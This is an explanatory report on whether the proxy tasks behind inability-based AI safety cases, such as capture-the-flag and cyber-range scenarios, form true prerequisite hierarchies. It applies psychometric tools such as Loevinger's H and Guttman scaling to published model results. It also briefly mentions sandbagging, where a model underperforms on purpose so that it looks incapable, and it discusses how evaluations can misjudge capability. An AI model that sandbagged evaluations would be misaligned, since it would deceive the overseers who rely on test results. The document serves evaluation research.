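# Testing whether AI capability tasks form a prerequisite hierarchy across models

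## Why a failed proxy task is taken as evidence of safety

Before they release a large language model, developers test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, attack a power grid or do comparable damage. Nobody can carry out such acts as a test, so testers give the model safer proxy tasks instead. If the model fails, the developer may argue that it is safe because it cannot cause the harm, which is known as an *inability argument*. The argument assumes an order among tasks, in which any model able to commit the dangerous act would also pass the proxy task. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing, has methods for checking such assumptions against results from many test-takers, which can be language models.

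The complete harmful act is the *threat task*, and the safer exercise is the *proxy task*. In computer security, the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the contestant must exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Scoring is automatic because the contestant either has the flag or does not. If a model fails nearly all the CTFs its testers set, its developer might conclude that the model could not help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and release the model.

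### The argument step by step

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, wrote out the standard form of this reasoning. A safety case is a structured rationale, familiar from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. The inability version has six premises:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or AI systems could cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the systems.
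2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies. *This is the premise that needs an order among tasks.*
3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at the proxy tasks.
5. The systems will keep failing for as long as they are in use, even as they learn or as people modify them.
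6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with users and with the AI systems.

A developer can work on most of this list directly, by fine-tuning harder, hiring a better red team or testing again after release. But the premise about the design of the proxy tasks connects the tests to the harm, and running more proxy tasks on the model in question does nothing to establish it. If T is the ability to do the threat task and P is the ability to do the proxy task, the premise is that a model without P also lacks T. This is logically equivalent to T ⇒ P, meaning that every model that can do the threat task can do the proxy task. The proxy task is then a *prerequisite* of the threat task. A single model with T but without P would refute the premise.

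The premise is much more plausible for some proxies than for others. Clymer and colleagues consider a strategy in which an AI system survives and replicates on the internet, making a profit until it has amassed significant money. Their illustrative proxy is using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. A system that earned its money some other way could fail this test and still be dangerous. For stealing another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) through a laboratory's network, the proxy is identifying authentication vulnerabilities from a list of relevant information. This is closer to a necessary step, though a thief with a stolen password could skip it.

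Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, in which developers show that the model fails even on much easier versions of the threat task. This also assumes an order, since these failures are little evidence of safety unless every model becomes able to do the easier versions before the threat task itself.

### What supports the premise

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to justify inferring safety from failed proxy tasks for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into smaller claims that can be checked against test results. One branch concerns a technically minded non-expert who, with the model's help, would perform like a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Two suites of capture-the-flag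 (CTF) challenges serve as proxies for that threat, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, and each has a score that the model must not exceed. The paper defines the proxies as adequate if staying below those scores implies that the threat is of no concern.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that the exercises may resemble steps the attacker has to take. This is the closest the template comes to explaining why success on the exercises would be necessary for the attack, and it works only if the attack has no route around those steps. Alternatively, the exercises may predict success at the real activity. The template defines proxy tasks as ones on which performance correlates with the high-level capability. A correlation allows exceptions, so a model could fail the proxy tasks and still have the capability, which would be impossible if the tasks were prerequisites.

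Specialists can also estimate how well a given kind of attacker would do on the suite, and experiments with people can calibrate the scores. But both sources describe human attackers, whose skills tend to occur in familiar combinations, and a language model's skills may not. One concern Goemans and colleagues list is that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

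The template relies on an ordering among threats as well as one between proxy and threat. Developers are to examine at least the "easiest" threats, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, on the grounds that a model unable to enable these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere.

Drawing these orders explicitly would help. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe how to do this in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, where they discuss scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. Evaluators first draw a *capability graph*, a network of capabilities joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. They then choose and run tasks that measure these capabilities, turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into a probability for the dangerous capability. Balesni and colleagues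 observe that, in practice, evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities.

An arrow in such a graph can stand for a dependency or an influence. If attacking infrastructure *depends* on discovering vulnerabilities, failure at discovery rules the attack out, but if skill at discovery only helps, failure just makes the attack less likely. Balesni and colleagues also require tests for every capability in the graph, or confidence that weakness on the existing tests predicts weakness on the missing ones. They concede that the transfer of ability or inability between related tasks is often not straightforward.

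### The objection that nobody has justified it

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy task shows safety only if success at the proxy is "a necessary requirement" for success at the dangerous task, so a single unanticipated alternative path breaks the inference. They think developers might be able to defend the assumption that the proxy is necessary for human misuse, provided that evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems may exploit weaknesses in inhuman ways that require no competence at the proxy.

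Developers often look for early warning of dangerous capabilities in future models by watching for precursor capabilities, which are supposed to appear first. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some sequences are predictable. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that the necessity of precursors, as a general assumption, "cannot, at present, be rigorously justified". In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they add that a precursor and a dangerous capability might arrive together if some third factor produced both.

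They propose a regulatory remedy in which developers state and justify such assumptions, and development stops where the justification is inadequate. But some of the evidence they find missing can be obtained. If one task really is a prerequisite of another, no model should be able to do the harder task but not the easier one. Many test results already exist that could be used to check this prediction.

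### Whether developers still argue this way

Developers do treat a failed proxy task as evidence of safety, though for a shrinking range of harms. Google DeepMind (2024) built its safety framework around "early warning evaluations" meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level. In its revision, Google DeepMind (2025) kept these evaluations as the core of a broader assessment. The industry has become more cautious about single tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers should judge cyber thresholds on cumulative evidence, but it remains unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

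OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) contains the plainest current statement of the premise. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. It tests models on professional-level CTFs, CVE-Bench (a benchmark of real web-application vulnerabilities), and simulated networks (cyber ranges). OpenAI writes that "excelling on all three evaluations is necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

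The two halves of that sentence have different support. OpenAI explains "not sufficient" at length, noting for example that the simulated networks have no active defenders. For "necessary", it relies on an analysis of past incidents that caused severe harm, all of which required skill at finding exploits, automating an attack end to end and operating consistently. This argument is reasonable, but it generalises from attacks that have already happened, and it also assumes that each benchmark captures its skill. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 Instant as High when it had passed 10 of 13 cyber-range scenarios, so "excelling" cannot mean passing every one.

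The same document makes a bolder inference about AI self-improvement. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests for GPT-5.5 Instant because the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence evaluations, and it placed the model below High. This inference relies on a ranking of models instead of a proxy task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had made a related argument about OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They trained it on CTFs to make it as capable an attacker as possible, found that it still underperformed o3, and noted that o3 was itself below High.

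The inability argument no longer holds for cyberattacks by the strongest models. OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in every category it tracks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that CTF scores then rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, rates its three models High in both cybersecurity and biology, and still below that threshold only in self-improvement. By September, OpenAI had given a model its highest cyber rating, Critical, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

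Anthropic has met a similar problem in assessing the risk from automating research. In February it argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the argument and found the conclusion inadequately supported. According to a commentator's reading in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk low in August, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. An argument that models lack a capability depends on their failing such tests, so tests they pass cannot support it.

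### Reading a results table

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant also contains a small sample of the kind of data that could test the premise. It reports how four models did on the 13 cyber-range scenarios. The *results table* below covers four of those scenarios, with one row per model and one column per task. "C2" stands for command and control, the channel an intruder uses to direct a compromised machine. EDR Evasion means evading software that detects intrusions, and CA/DNS Hijacking means forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic.

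| Model | Basic C2 | Medium C2 | EDR Evasion | CA/DNS Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | **fail** | **pass** | fail | fail |

The tasks that a model passes make up its *solved set*. GPT-5.5 Instant passed Medium C2 but failed Basic C2, even though OpenAI describes Medium C2 as an expanded version of Basic C2. Passing a harder task while failing its supposed prerequisite is called a *violation*.

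A result that seems to contradict the order may instead reflect how passes and fails were recorded. OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at each scenario and recorded a pass if at least one succeeded. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, independently each time, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%. The table would then show a fail for something the model can do, which is called a *slip*.

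The opposite error is a *lucky pass*, where a model succeeds by guessing, memory or a shortcut, without the ability the task is meant to test. Allowing more attempts reduces slips but makes lucky passes more likely. If some fluke works on 5% of attempts, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16). Memory is a particular worry with CTFs because models may have seen published solutions during training, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. The scoring rule also has to be the same in every column, because a more lenient rule on the harder task can create false violations of the hierarchy. OpenAI scores CTFs by whether any of 12 attempts succeeds, but scores CVE-Bench by the average success of single attempts because it wants to measure consistency there.

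A test result depends not only on the model but also on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark. With new tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If testers put more effort into elicitation on the threat task than on the proxy task, that difference alone can produce a violation of the hierarchy. A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, and the result would look like any other failure.

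GPT-5.5 Instant may have failed Basic C2 or passed Medium C2 by chance. Basic C2 may also not be a prerequisite for Medium C2. In Basic C2, the model must discover which communication channels a network allows. In Medium C2, it must reach a target through an intermediary with an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges, and it may be able to do this without first discovering the allowed channels. More attempts at Basic C2 could show whether the failure was due to chance, and the logs of the successful Medium C2 runs would show whether the model had to find an allowed channel.

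## What it means for one task to be a prerequisite of another

Someone who calls Basic C2 a prerequisite of Medium C2 might mean that no system could manage Medium C2 without it, or merely that more models pass it. At least five claims go by the same name, and evidence for one can be worthless for another:

- *Necessity*: no possible system could do the harder task without being able to do the easier one.
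- *Inclusion*: in a given population of models, none can do the harder task without being able to do the easier one.
- *Difficulty order*: fewer models pass the harder task than the easier one.
- *Correlation*: models that score well on one task tend to score well on the other.
- *Learning order*: during training, the easier ability appears before the harder one.

An inability argument depends on necessity, or at least on inclusion in a population that contains the model under test.

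Published proposals differ in which claim they rely on. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) claims necessity. It defines "precursory capabilities" as skills without which a given action is impossible, an idea inspired by the event trees used in nuclear safety. In one example, a thief needs locksmithing to empty a vault, and locksmithing requires precision and hand-eye coordination. These skills aren't strictly necessary, because the thief could bribe the guard instead. The paper's example from scheming is better. A system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can reason about the fact that others can affect it. Here the easier ability is part of what the harder one means, so a system cannot have the harder one without it.

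*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of such skills for each dangerous capability. This would make developers' tests easier to compare, but experts can agree on a skill that the capability doesn't require.

Other proposals accept correlation, or combine it with necessity. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes some proxies as measuring knowledge "highly correlated" with the dangerous capability, and others as activities that "might be necessary" to carry out the threat. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends choosing proxies by how well they predict results on similar tasks, and gives an R² above 0.25 as an example threshold.

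### Which claims follow from which

Necessity is the strongest of the five. If no possible system can do the harder task without being able to do the easier one, no actual model can either, so inclusion holds in every population. Each saved version of a partly trained model is also a system, so the harder ability cannot appear before the easier one during training, though both may appear at once.

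If inclusion holds, at least as many models pass the easier task as the harder one, with a tie if the same models pass both. Results on the two tasks are also positively correlated, provided that some model passes the harder task and some model fails the easier one. But the correlation may be tiny. If 39 of 40 models pass the easier task and one of those 39 passes the harder one, inclusion is perfect but the correlation coefficient is 0.03.

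Difficulty order, correlation and learning order guarantee none of the other claims. The table below assumes results free of slips and lucky passes.

| If this holds | Necessity | Inclusion | Difficulty order | Correlation | Learning order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | – | yes | yes, or a tie | yes, if results vary | yes, or a tie |
| Inclusion | no | – | yes, or a tie | yes, if results vary | no |
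| Difficulty order | no | no | – | no | no |
| Correlation | no | no | no | – | no |
| Learning order | no | no | no | no | – |

Inclusion, difficulty order and correlation can all hold without necessity or learning order. Suppose a few models learn to translate Icelandic from their training text, and developers later teach most models, including all of these, to use a web browser. Every finished model that translates Icelandic can then use a browser, fewer models translate Icelandic than use a browser, and the two skills correlate. But these models learned to translate Icelandic first, and doing so does not require knowing how to use a browser.

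Suppose that 20 of 40 models pass a French test, 20 pass a German test, and 16 pass both. The correlation between the results is strong, at 0.6, but neither test is harder, and four models pass only the French test while four others pass only the German test. A strong correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that one test is harder than the other, or that every model that passes one also passes the other.

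Learning order fails to guarantee anything because models can forget. Imagine 40 models that all learn the easier task, after which 30 go through further training that teaches them the harder task and erases the easier one. The easier ability came first in every case. Yet 10 finished models pass the easier task, 30 pass the harder one, and none passes both. (A later section, "Whether skills appear in the same order during training", covers what real training runs show.)

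The remaining counterexample, a difficulty order with neither inclusion nor correlation, takes a little arithmetic.

### One pair of tasks in a two-by-two table

Suppose testers give two tasks to 40 models. Thirty pass the easier task and 12 pass the harder one. Sorting the models by both results gives four cells:

| | Passes easier | Fails easier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes harder | 9 | **3** | 12 |
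| Fails harder | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Only the cell in bold, which counts models that pass the harder task but fail the easier one, can refute inclusion. The nine models that pass both tasks meet the requirement of inclusion, and the seven that fail both are compatible with it. The 21 that pass only the easier task are also compatible with it, since a model may need more than the prerequisite to pass the harder task.

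*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures a "compositionality gap", the share of examples in which a model gets each of two steps right but the combination wrong. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) found the same pattern in up to 18% of the two-step questions that a model answered wrongly. These failures show that being able to do each step is not sufficient for doing the combined task, but they are not evidence that a model can do the combined task without being able to do the steps.

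A count in the bold cell still needs checking, because the test may be faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four common defects: a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguous wording, and a question that requires an unintended skill. Any of these could make a capable model fail the easier task.

Suppose that the three violations are genuine. The hierarchy may still look respectable, because fewer models pass the harder task and 9 of the 12 that do, or 75%, also pass the easier one. But 30 of all 40 models pass the easier task, which is also 75%. Passing the harder task therefore gives no information about whether a model passes the easier one, and the two results are statistically independent. The number of violations to expect under independence is the number of models that pass the harder task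 times the share that fail the easier one:

expected violations = 12 × 10/40 = 3

The percentage of models passing the harder task that also pass the easier one needs to be compared with the percentage of all models that pass the easier one. If nearly every model passes the easier task, nearly every model that passes the harder one will pass it too, even if the harder task doesn't depend on the easier one.

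Now suppose there is only one violation. The 12 models that pass the harder task divide into 11 that pass the easier one and one that fails it. The psychologist Jane Loevinger devised a coefficient, H, that compares the observed violations with those expected under independence:

H = 1 − observed/expected = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67

H is 1 when there are no violations, 0 when there are as many as independence predicts, and negative when there are more. Psychometricians call a violation a Guttman error, and *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* gives H in this form. Stochl, Jones and Croudace (2012), in *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses*, define it as the covariance of the two results divided by the largest covariance possible given how many people pass each. The two definitions agree. With one violation,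 the covariance is 11/40 − (12/40 × 30/40) = 0.05. With none, it would be 12/40 − (12/40 × 30/40) = 0.075. Dividing 0.05 by 0.075 gives 0.67 again. (Loevinger's coefficients for whole sets of tasks belong to Guttman scaling, the subject of the next section.)

An H of 0.67 means that there were two thirds fewer violations than expected if the two tasks were unrelated. Inclusion is still false if even one of the observed violations is genuine. In a sample this small, an H of 0.67 is also not strong evidence against independence, because unrelated tasks would produce at most one violation about 11% of the time and none about 1.5% of the time.

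Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for H here. Even with no violations, the correlation between these two tasks is only 0.38, because so many models pass the easier task and fail the harder one. That corresponds to an R² of 0.14, so a perfect prerequisite would fall below the 0.25 threshold suggested in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* if testers applied it to these results. The French and German tests would exceed it, with an R² of 0.36, even though four models pass only the French test and four pass only the German test.

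### Inclusion without necessity

If no violation turns up, the easier task may be necessary for the harder one, but a common cause could produce the same table.

If general ability runs from 0 to 10, and models pass the easier task at 3 or above and the harder task at 7 or above, then every model that passes the harder task will also pass the easier one, even if the two have no step in common. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a third factor may be behind both a precursor and a dangerous capability, and this worry applies to inclusion as much as to timing.

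*Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* treats household assets as a hierarchy, in which owning one implies the ability to own everything lower down. The statistical model behind the scale assumes that ownership depends on a common trait, such as socio-economic position, and not on which other assets the household has. Every family with a car might also have a radio, even though a car doesn't need a radio to run.

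Psychometricians use H to judge whether a set of questions measures one underlying trait. A common cause would produce a high H, so a high H does not prove that one task depends on another.

In language models, performance on unrelated tasks can have a common cause. Hardy and colleagues hypothesise that the models' shared objective, predicting the next piece of internet text, dominates their performance across very different benchmarks. If so, a single scale of ability might describe most models fairly well, and unrelated tasks would fall in order along it. Shared training data can also link unrelated skills, though more narrowly. If several developers train on the same collection of hacking tutorials, their models may all acquire two unrelated skills from it, while models trained without it acquire neither. Ten models from one family may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

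A specially trained model can break such a pattern. Perhaps every general-purpose language model that can beat a grandmaster at chess can also summarise a news article. But a chess engine can beat the grandmaster without being able to summarise anything, and the same would be true of a small language model trained only on records of chess games. If the 40 models above show no violations and testers add one specialist that passes the harder task but fails the easier one, H falls from 1 to 0.71. More importantly, the specialist proves that passing the easier task was never necessary for passing the harder one.

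### Does a safety argument need more than inclusion?

A developer might reply that chess engines are irrelevant because not every possible system will be released. If no model that will actually exist can do the threat task without also being able to do the proxy task, then a model that fails the proxy task is safe, whatever the reason for the pattern.

This is logically correct and rules out far-fetched counterexamples, but it is hard to know which models will exist. A results table covers models that testers have already examined, while the safety argument concerns a new model and any later modifications of it. Clymer and colleagues already require that systems still fail the proxy tasks after people modify them. But modifying a system can also break the connection between the proxy and the threat. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on the steps of a particular attack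 is deliberately building a specialist. Fine-tuning the model on the proxy task, as the standard inability argument requires, does not test what this attacker would do.

Developers can break the connection too. Suppose a developer removes all CTF solutions from the training data, and the resulting model fails the CTFs. If CTF skill is necessary for a real attack, the model can't carry out the attack either. If both depend on general ability instead, the developer may have lowered the test score without reducing the danger. Removing the easier ability from a model and checking whether the harder one survives would therefore be more informative than counting existing models. So would training a model directly on the harder task and checking whether it also learns the easier one.

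Training also affects how often violations occur. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B on 2,500 school maths problems, varying the proportion of easy and hard ones. Models trained on a larger share of hard problems were generally more likely to solve an easier problem when they had solved its harder partner, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. A violation rate measured on models trained one way may therefore not hold for models trained another way.

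So the reply works for a population that the developer can describe and has reason to think will stay the same, such as general-purpose models with similar training and no special preparation for either task. That may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer controls fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, the prerequisite must be much closer to strictly necessary.

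### When the harder task contains the easier one

Necessity is most plausible when doing the harder task involves doing the easier one. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, ConsisEval, out of such pairs in mathematics, coding and following instructions. They took easy problems from public datasets, had GPT-4 extend each into harder versions, and had people select and correct the results. The harder problem had to require all the steps, knowledge or ability needed for the easier one, and something more. In one pair, the easier question is how many bedrooms John has if he owns two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder question is how many windows those bedrooms have if each has two.

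Many supposed prerequisite hierarchies rest only on someone's judgement that one task is easier than another, which usually reflects what people find easy. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that a task trivial for a human may not be trivial for a language model, and gives counting as an example.

Human intuition about which problems are harder for a model can be far off. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and on a river-crossing puzzle. The models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi only when the solution took around 255 moves, but they already had trouble with a river crossing that takes 11. The paper concludes that which problem is easier for a model depends on the training data as well as on complexity.

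*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes cases in which a GPT-4-based maths tutor solved a problem correctly but failed to find the first mistake in someone else's solution, as well as cases of the reverse. The first kind of case violates an ordering that puts checking before solving on the guess that checking is easier. A violation like this shows that the guess was wrong for that model. It does not show that the model skipped a necessary step, since nobody had established that solving requires checking.

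Pairs with shared steps are better evidence, but even they do not guarantee necessity. The question about windows has a second solution. Three bedrooms with two windows each make six windows per house, and two houses make 12. Someone who works this way never calculates the total number of bedrooms. The ability to multiply small numbers is still a prerequisite, but the particular intermediate result is not. (Knowledge space theory, covered in a later section, can represent such alternative routes.)

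The measured results are also less orderly than the construction suggests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 88.1% of ConsisEval's easier coding problems when it had solved the harder partner, and 85.5% of the easier problems overall. Calculated across question pairs for one model, instead of across models for one pair, H is 1 − 11.9/14.5, or about 0.18. The model may still have had the easier skills, because Yang and colleagues estimated its chance of success on a single attempt, and occasional slips would lower the figure even if it could solve every easy problem.

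Slips aside, a model can appear to do the whole without the part for at least three other reasons.

A model that cannot multiply large numbers can still solve a problem that involves multiplying them if it has a calculator. The multiplication is still necessary, but the model doesn't have to do it. Similarly, in a real attack, a person may supply an exploit that the model could not write. As with other elicitation, models should have the same tools when tested on both tasks, especially since a tool that helps one model can hinder another. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested language models on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. When the models had a fuller command-line terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%.

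A model may have memorised the answer to the harder question as a single fact. Meng and colleagues guarded against this in questions that require a chain of documents by discarding every question that the models could answer with any of the required documents missing. For example, one question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another gives the position, chief of protocol.

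Gemma 3 27B still sometimes answered a two-step question correctly while failing only the first step, such as naming the actress. These violations made up 7% of its correct two-step answers when the question and both documents were in English, and 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. In these cases the first document still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' measured influence on the answer, and adding other documents on similar topics made performance drop sharply. So the model seems to have used the connecting information without being able to state it when asked. Answering a two-step question may require having that information, but it evidently doesn't require being able to answer a separate question about it.

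Taking a step out of a larger task can make it harder, because the model must now understand a new question and answer it in the required form. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 reached the right answer to one easier maths problem, but then got it wrong by using a detail in the text that the answer did not need.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured this effect directly by comparing more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For example, asking a model which word is likely to come next is more demanding than reading off the probability it assigns to the correct word. Models generally did worse on the more demanding version, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The difference by size was statistically significant in three of the four areas studied.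 This is a problem for inability arguments, which apply mainly to weaker models, because a weak model may fail a proxy because of how the test presents it, yet be able to perform the same step during an attack.

A step-by-step test can make a prerequisite look unnecessary by giving away its answer. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark divides each capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. In one run, GPT-4o could not name the file that contained a flaw in the login system, but it answered the later questions and captured the flag. The next question had given it the file's name, so the run does not show that a model can capture the flag without identifying the file.

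As with Medium C2, the log of the successful run can help explain a violation. If the model performed the step there, the isolated test was at fault. If a tool or a tester supplied the step, the model may still need the ability when working alone. If the model reached the goal without the step, the step is not a prerequisite.

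## Guttman scaling: testing whether tasks form a single order

Safety tests often come as a series of increasingly difficult tasks, such as hacking exercises that stop just short of a real attack. Checking the tasks in pairs takes ten comparisons for five tasks and 45 for ten. Guttman scaling tests the whole series at once by measuring how closely the results fit a single order from easy to hard, in which any model that passes a task also passes every easier one.

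The sociologist Louis Guttman devised the method to measure attitudes. When he described it in 1944, the US Army's Research Branch had already used it for about a year to study morale. Attitude questions can form a single order because someone who would welcome an immigrant into the family would presumably also accept one as a neighbour. According to the encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale*, researchers now almost never build attitude scales this way. But developmental psychologists still use the method to test whether children acquire skills in a fixed sequence, which is close to asking whether language models do.

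### The perfect scale

In a *perfect scale*, a model's total score determines which tasks it passed. If the tasks run from A (easiest) to E (hardest), a model that scores 3 must have passed A, B and C. Five tasks allow 2^5 = 32 patterns of passes and failures, but only six fit a perfect scale. For n tasks, n + 1 of the 2^n possible patterns fit, so for ten tasks only 11 of 1,024 do. Inclusion then holds for every pair of tasks, meaning that every tested model that passed the harder task also passed the easier one.

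Real results rarely fit a Guttman scale perfectly. Suppose six models take the five tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model's ideal pattern is the sequence of 1s and 0s that a perfect scale would require for its total number of passes.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Ideal pattern | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11000 | 0 |
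| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11100 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** | 0 | 3 | 11100 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11111 | 0 |
| 6 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 4 | 11110 | 2 |
| Passes | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | | 4 |

The *coefficient of reproducibility* is the share of cells that someone could fill in correctly from the models' totals alone:

reproducibility = 1 − errors/cells = 1 − 4/30 ≈ 0.867

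The value of 0.867 is below the customary minimum of 0.90. It also overstates how much the totals help, because many cells can be predicted correctly without them. Five of the six models pass A, so predicting a pass on A for every model gives five correct cells. Predicting the more common result for each task gives 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 20 correct cells out of 30. This share, 0.667, is the *minimum marginal reproducibility*.

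The *coefficient of scalability* measures how much of the remaining gap the totals close. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching handout, computes it as the improvement over the marginal figure divided by the largest improvement possible:

scalability = (0.867 − 0.667)/(1 − 0.667) = 0.60

Knowing the totals reduces the number of wrong cells from ten to four, a reduction of 0.60. This just meets the customary minimum of 0.60, but the results for these six models fail the other convention.

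### Ties and rival ways of counting

Tasks A and B have the same pass rate, so pass rates don't determine which goes first. If B goes first, Model 1's only pass is out of order, the errors rise from four to six, and reproducibility falls to 0.80. Tasks C and D also have the same pass rate, and swapping them keeps the total at four errors but moves two of those errors from Model 4 to Model 3.

*Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) describes a convention in statistical software that treats tied tasks as if they shared a column. Under that rule, only Model 6 is out of order. Guttman instead rearranged rows and columns to minimize errors. A similar method counts the fewest cells that must change for each model to match a permitted pattern. Model 4 needs one change (to a fail on D), and so does Model 6 (to a pass on A).

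Researchers can also merge tasks of similar difficulty. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* did this by counting infants as passing if they passed either of the two tasks. Merging A with B and C with D would make the six models' results form a perfect three-step scale, since Model 6 passes the merged first step by passing B.

| How errors are counted | Errors | Reproducibility |
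|---|---|---|
| Mismatches with the ideal pattern, A before B | 4 | 0.867 |
| Mismatches with the ideal pattern, B before A | 6 | 0.800 |
| Mismatches, with tied tasks sharing a column | 2 | 0.933 |
| Fewest cells to change for each model | 2 | 0.933 |
| Mismatches after merging tied tasks | 0 | 1.000 |

The coefficient of scalability also has more than one definition. The version above divides the four errors by the ten errors made by predicting the more common result in each column. Herbert Menzel, who proposed the coefficient in 1953, also counted the errors made by predicting the more common result in each row, and divided by the smaller of the two counts. Here the row count is eight, so scalability drops to 0.50. Other researchers use the same name for a coefficient that divides by the number of errors expected by chance. Linacre's simulations show that the two coefficients can differ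 widely on the same data.

### Why a good score can hide a bad violation

Models 4 and 6 each add two errors to the six-model table, but they affect a safety argument very differently. Model 4 passes D without passing C. Perhaps C and D are separate skills that both build on B, and Model 3 learned C while Model 4 learned D. The tasks would then not form a single order, but B could still be a prerequisite of both C and D.

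Model 6 passes the hardest task, E, and fails the easiest, A. If A were the proxy task and E the threat task, a developer who tested Model 6 only on A would have declared it safe. Model 6's results lower reproducibility no more than Model 4's swap of two neighbouring tasks, because reproducibility depends on how many cells are out of place, not on how far out of place they are.

Very easy and very hard tasks can make reproducibility even more misleading. Suppose that 36 of 40 models pass only an easy task and the other four pass only a hard one. Every model that passes the hard task fails the easy one, so the supposed order is as wrong as these pass rates allow. Yet only those four models have mismatches, two each, so reproducibility is 1 − 8/80 = 0.90, which meets the customary standard. The coefficient of scalability does detect the problem, because minimum marginal reproducibility is also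 0.90, which makes scalability zero.

Choosing the order after seeing the results also makes the tasks seem to fit a single order better than they do. Five tasks can be ordered in 120 ways and ten tasks in more than 3.6 million, so some order will usually fit fairly well by chance. A fairer test would fix the order in advance, or derive it from one group of models and check it on another.

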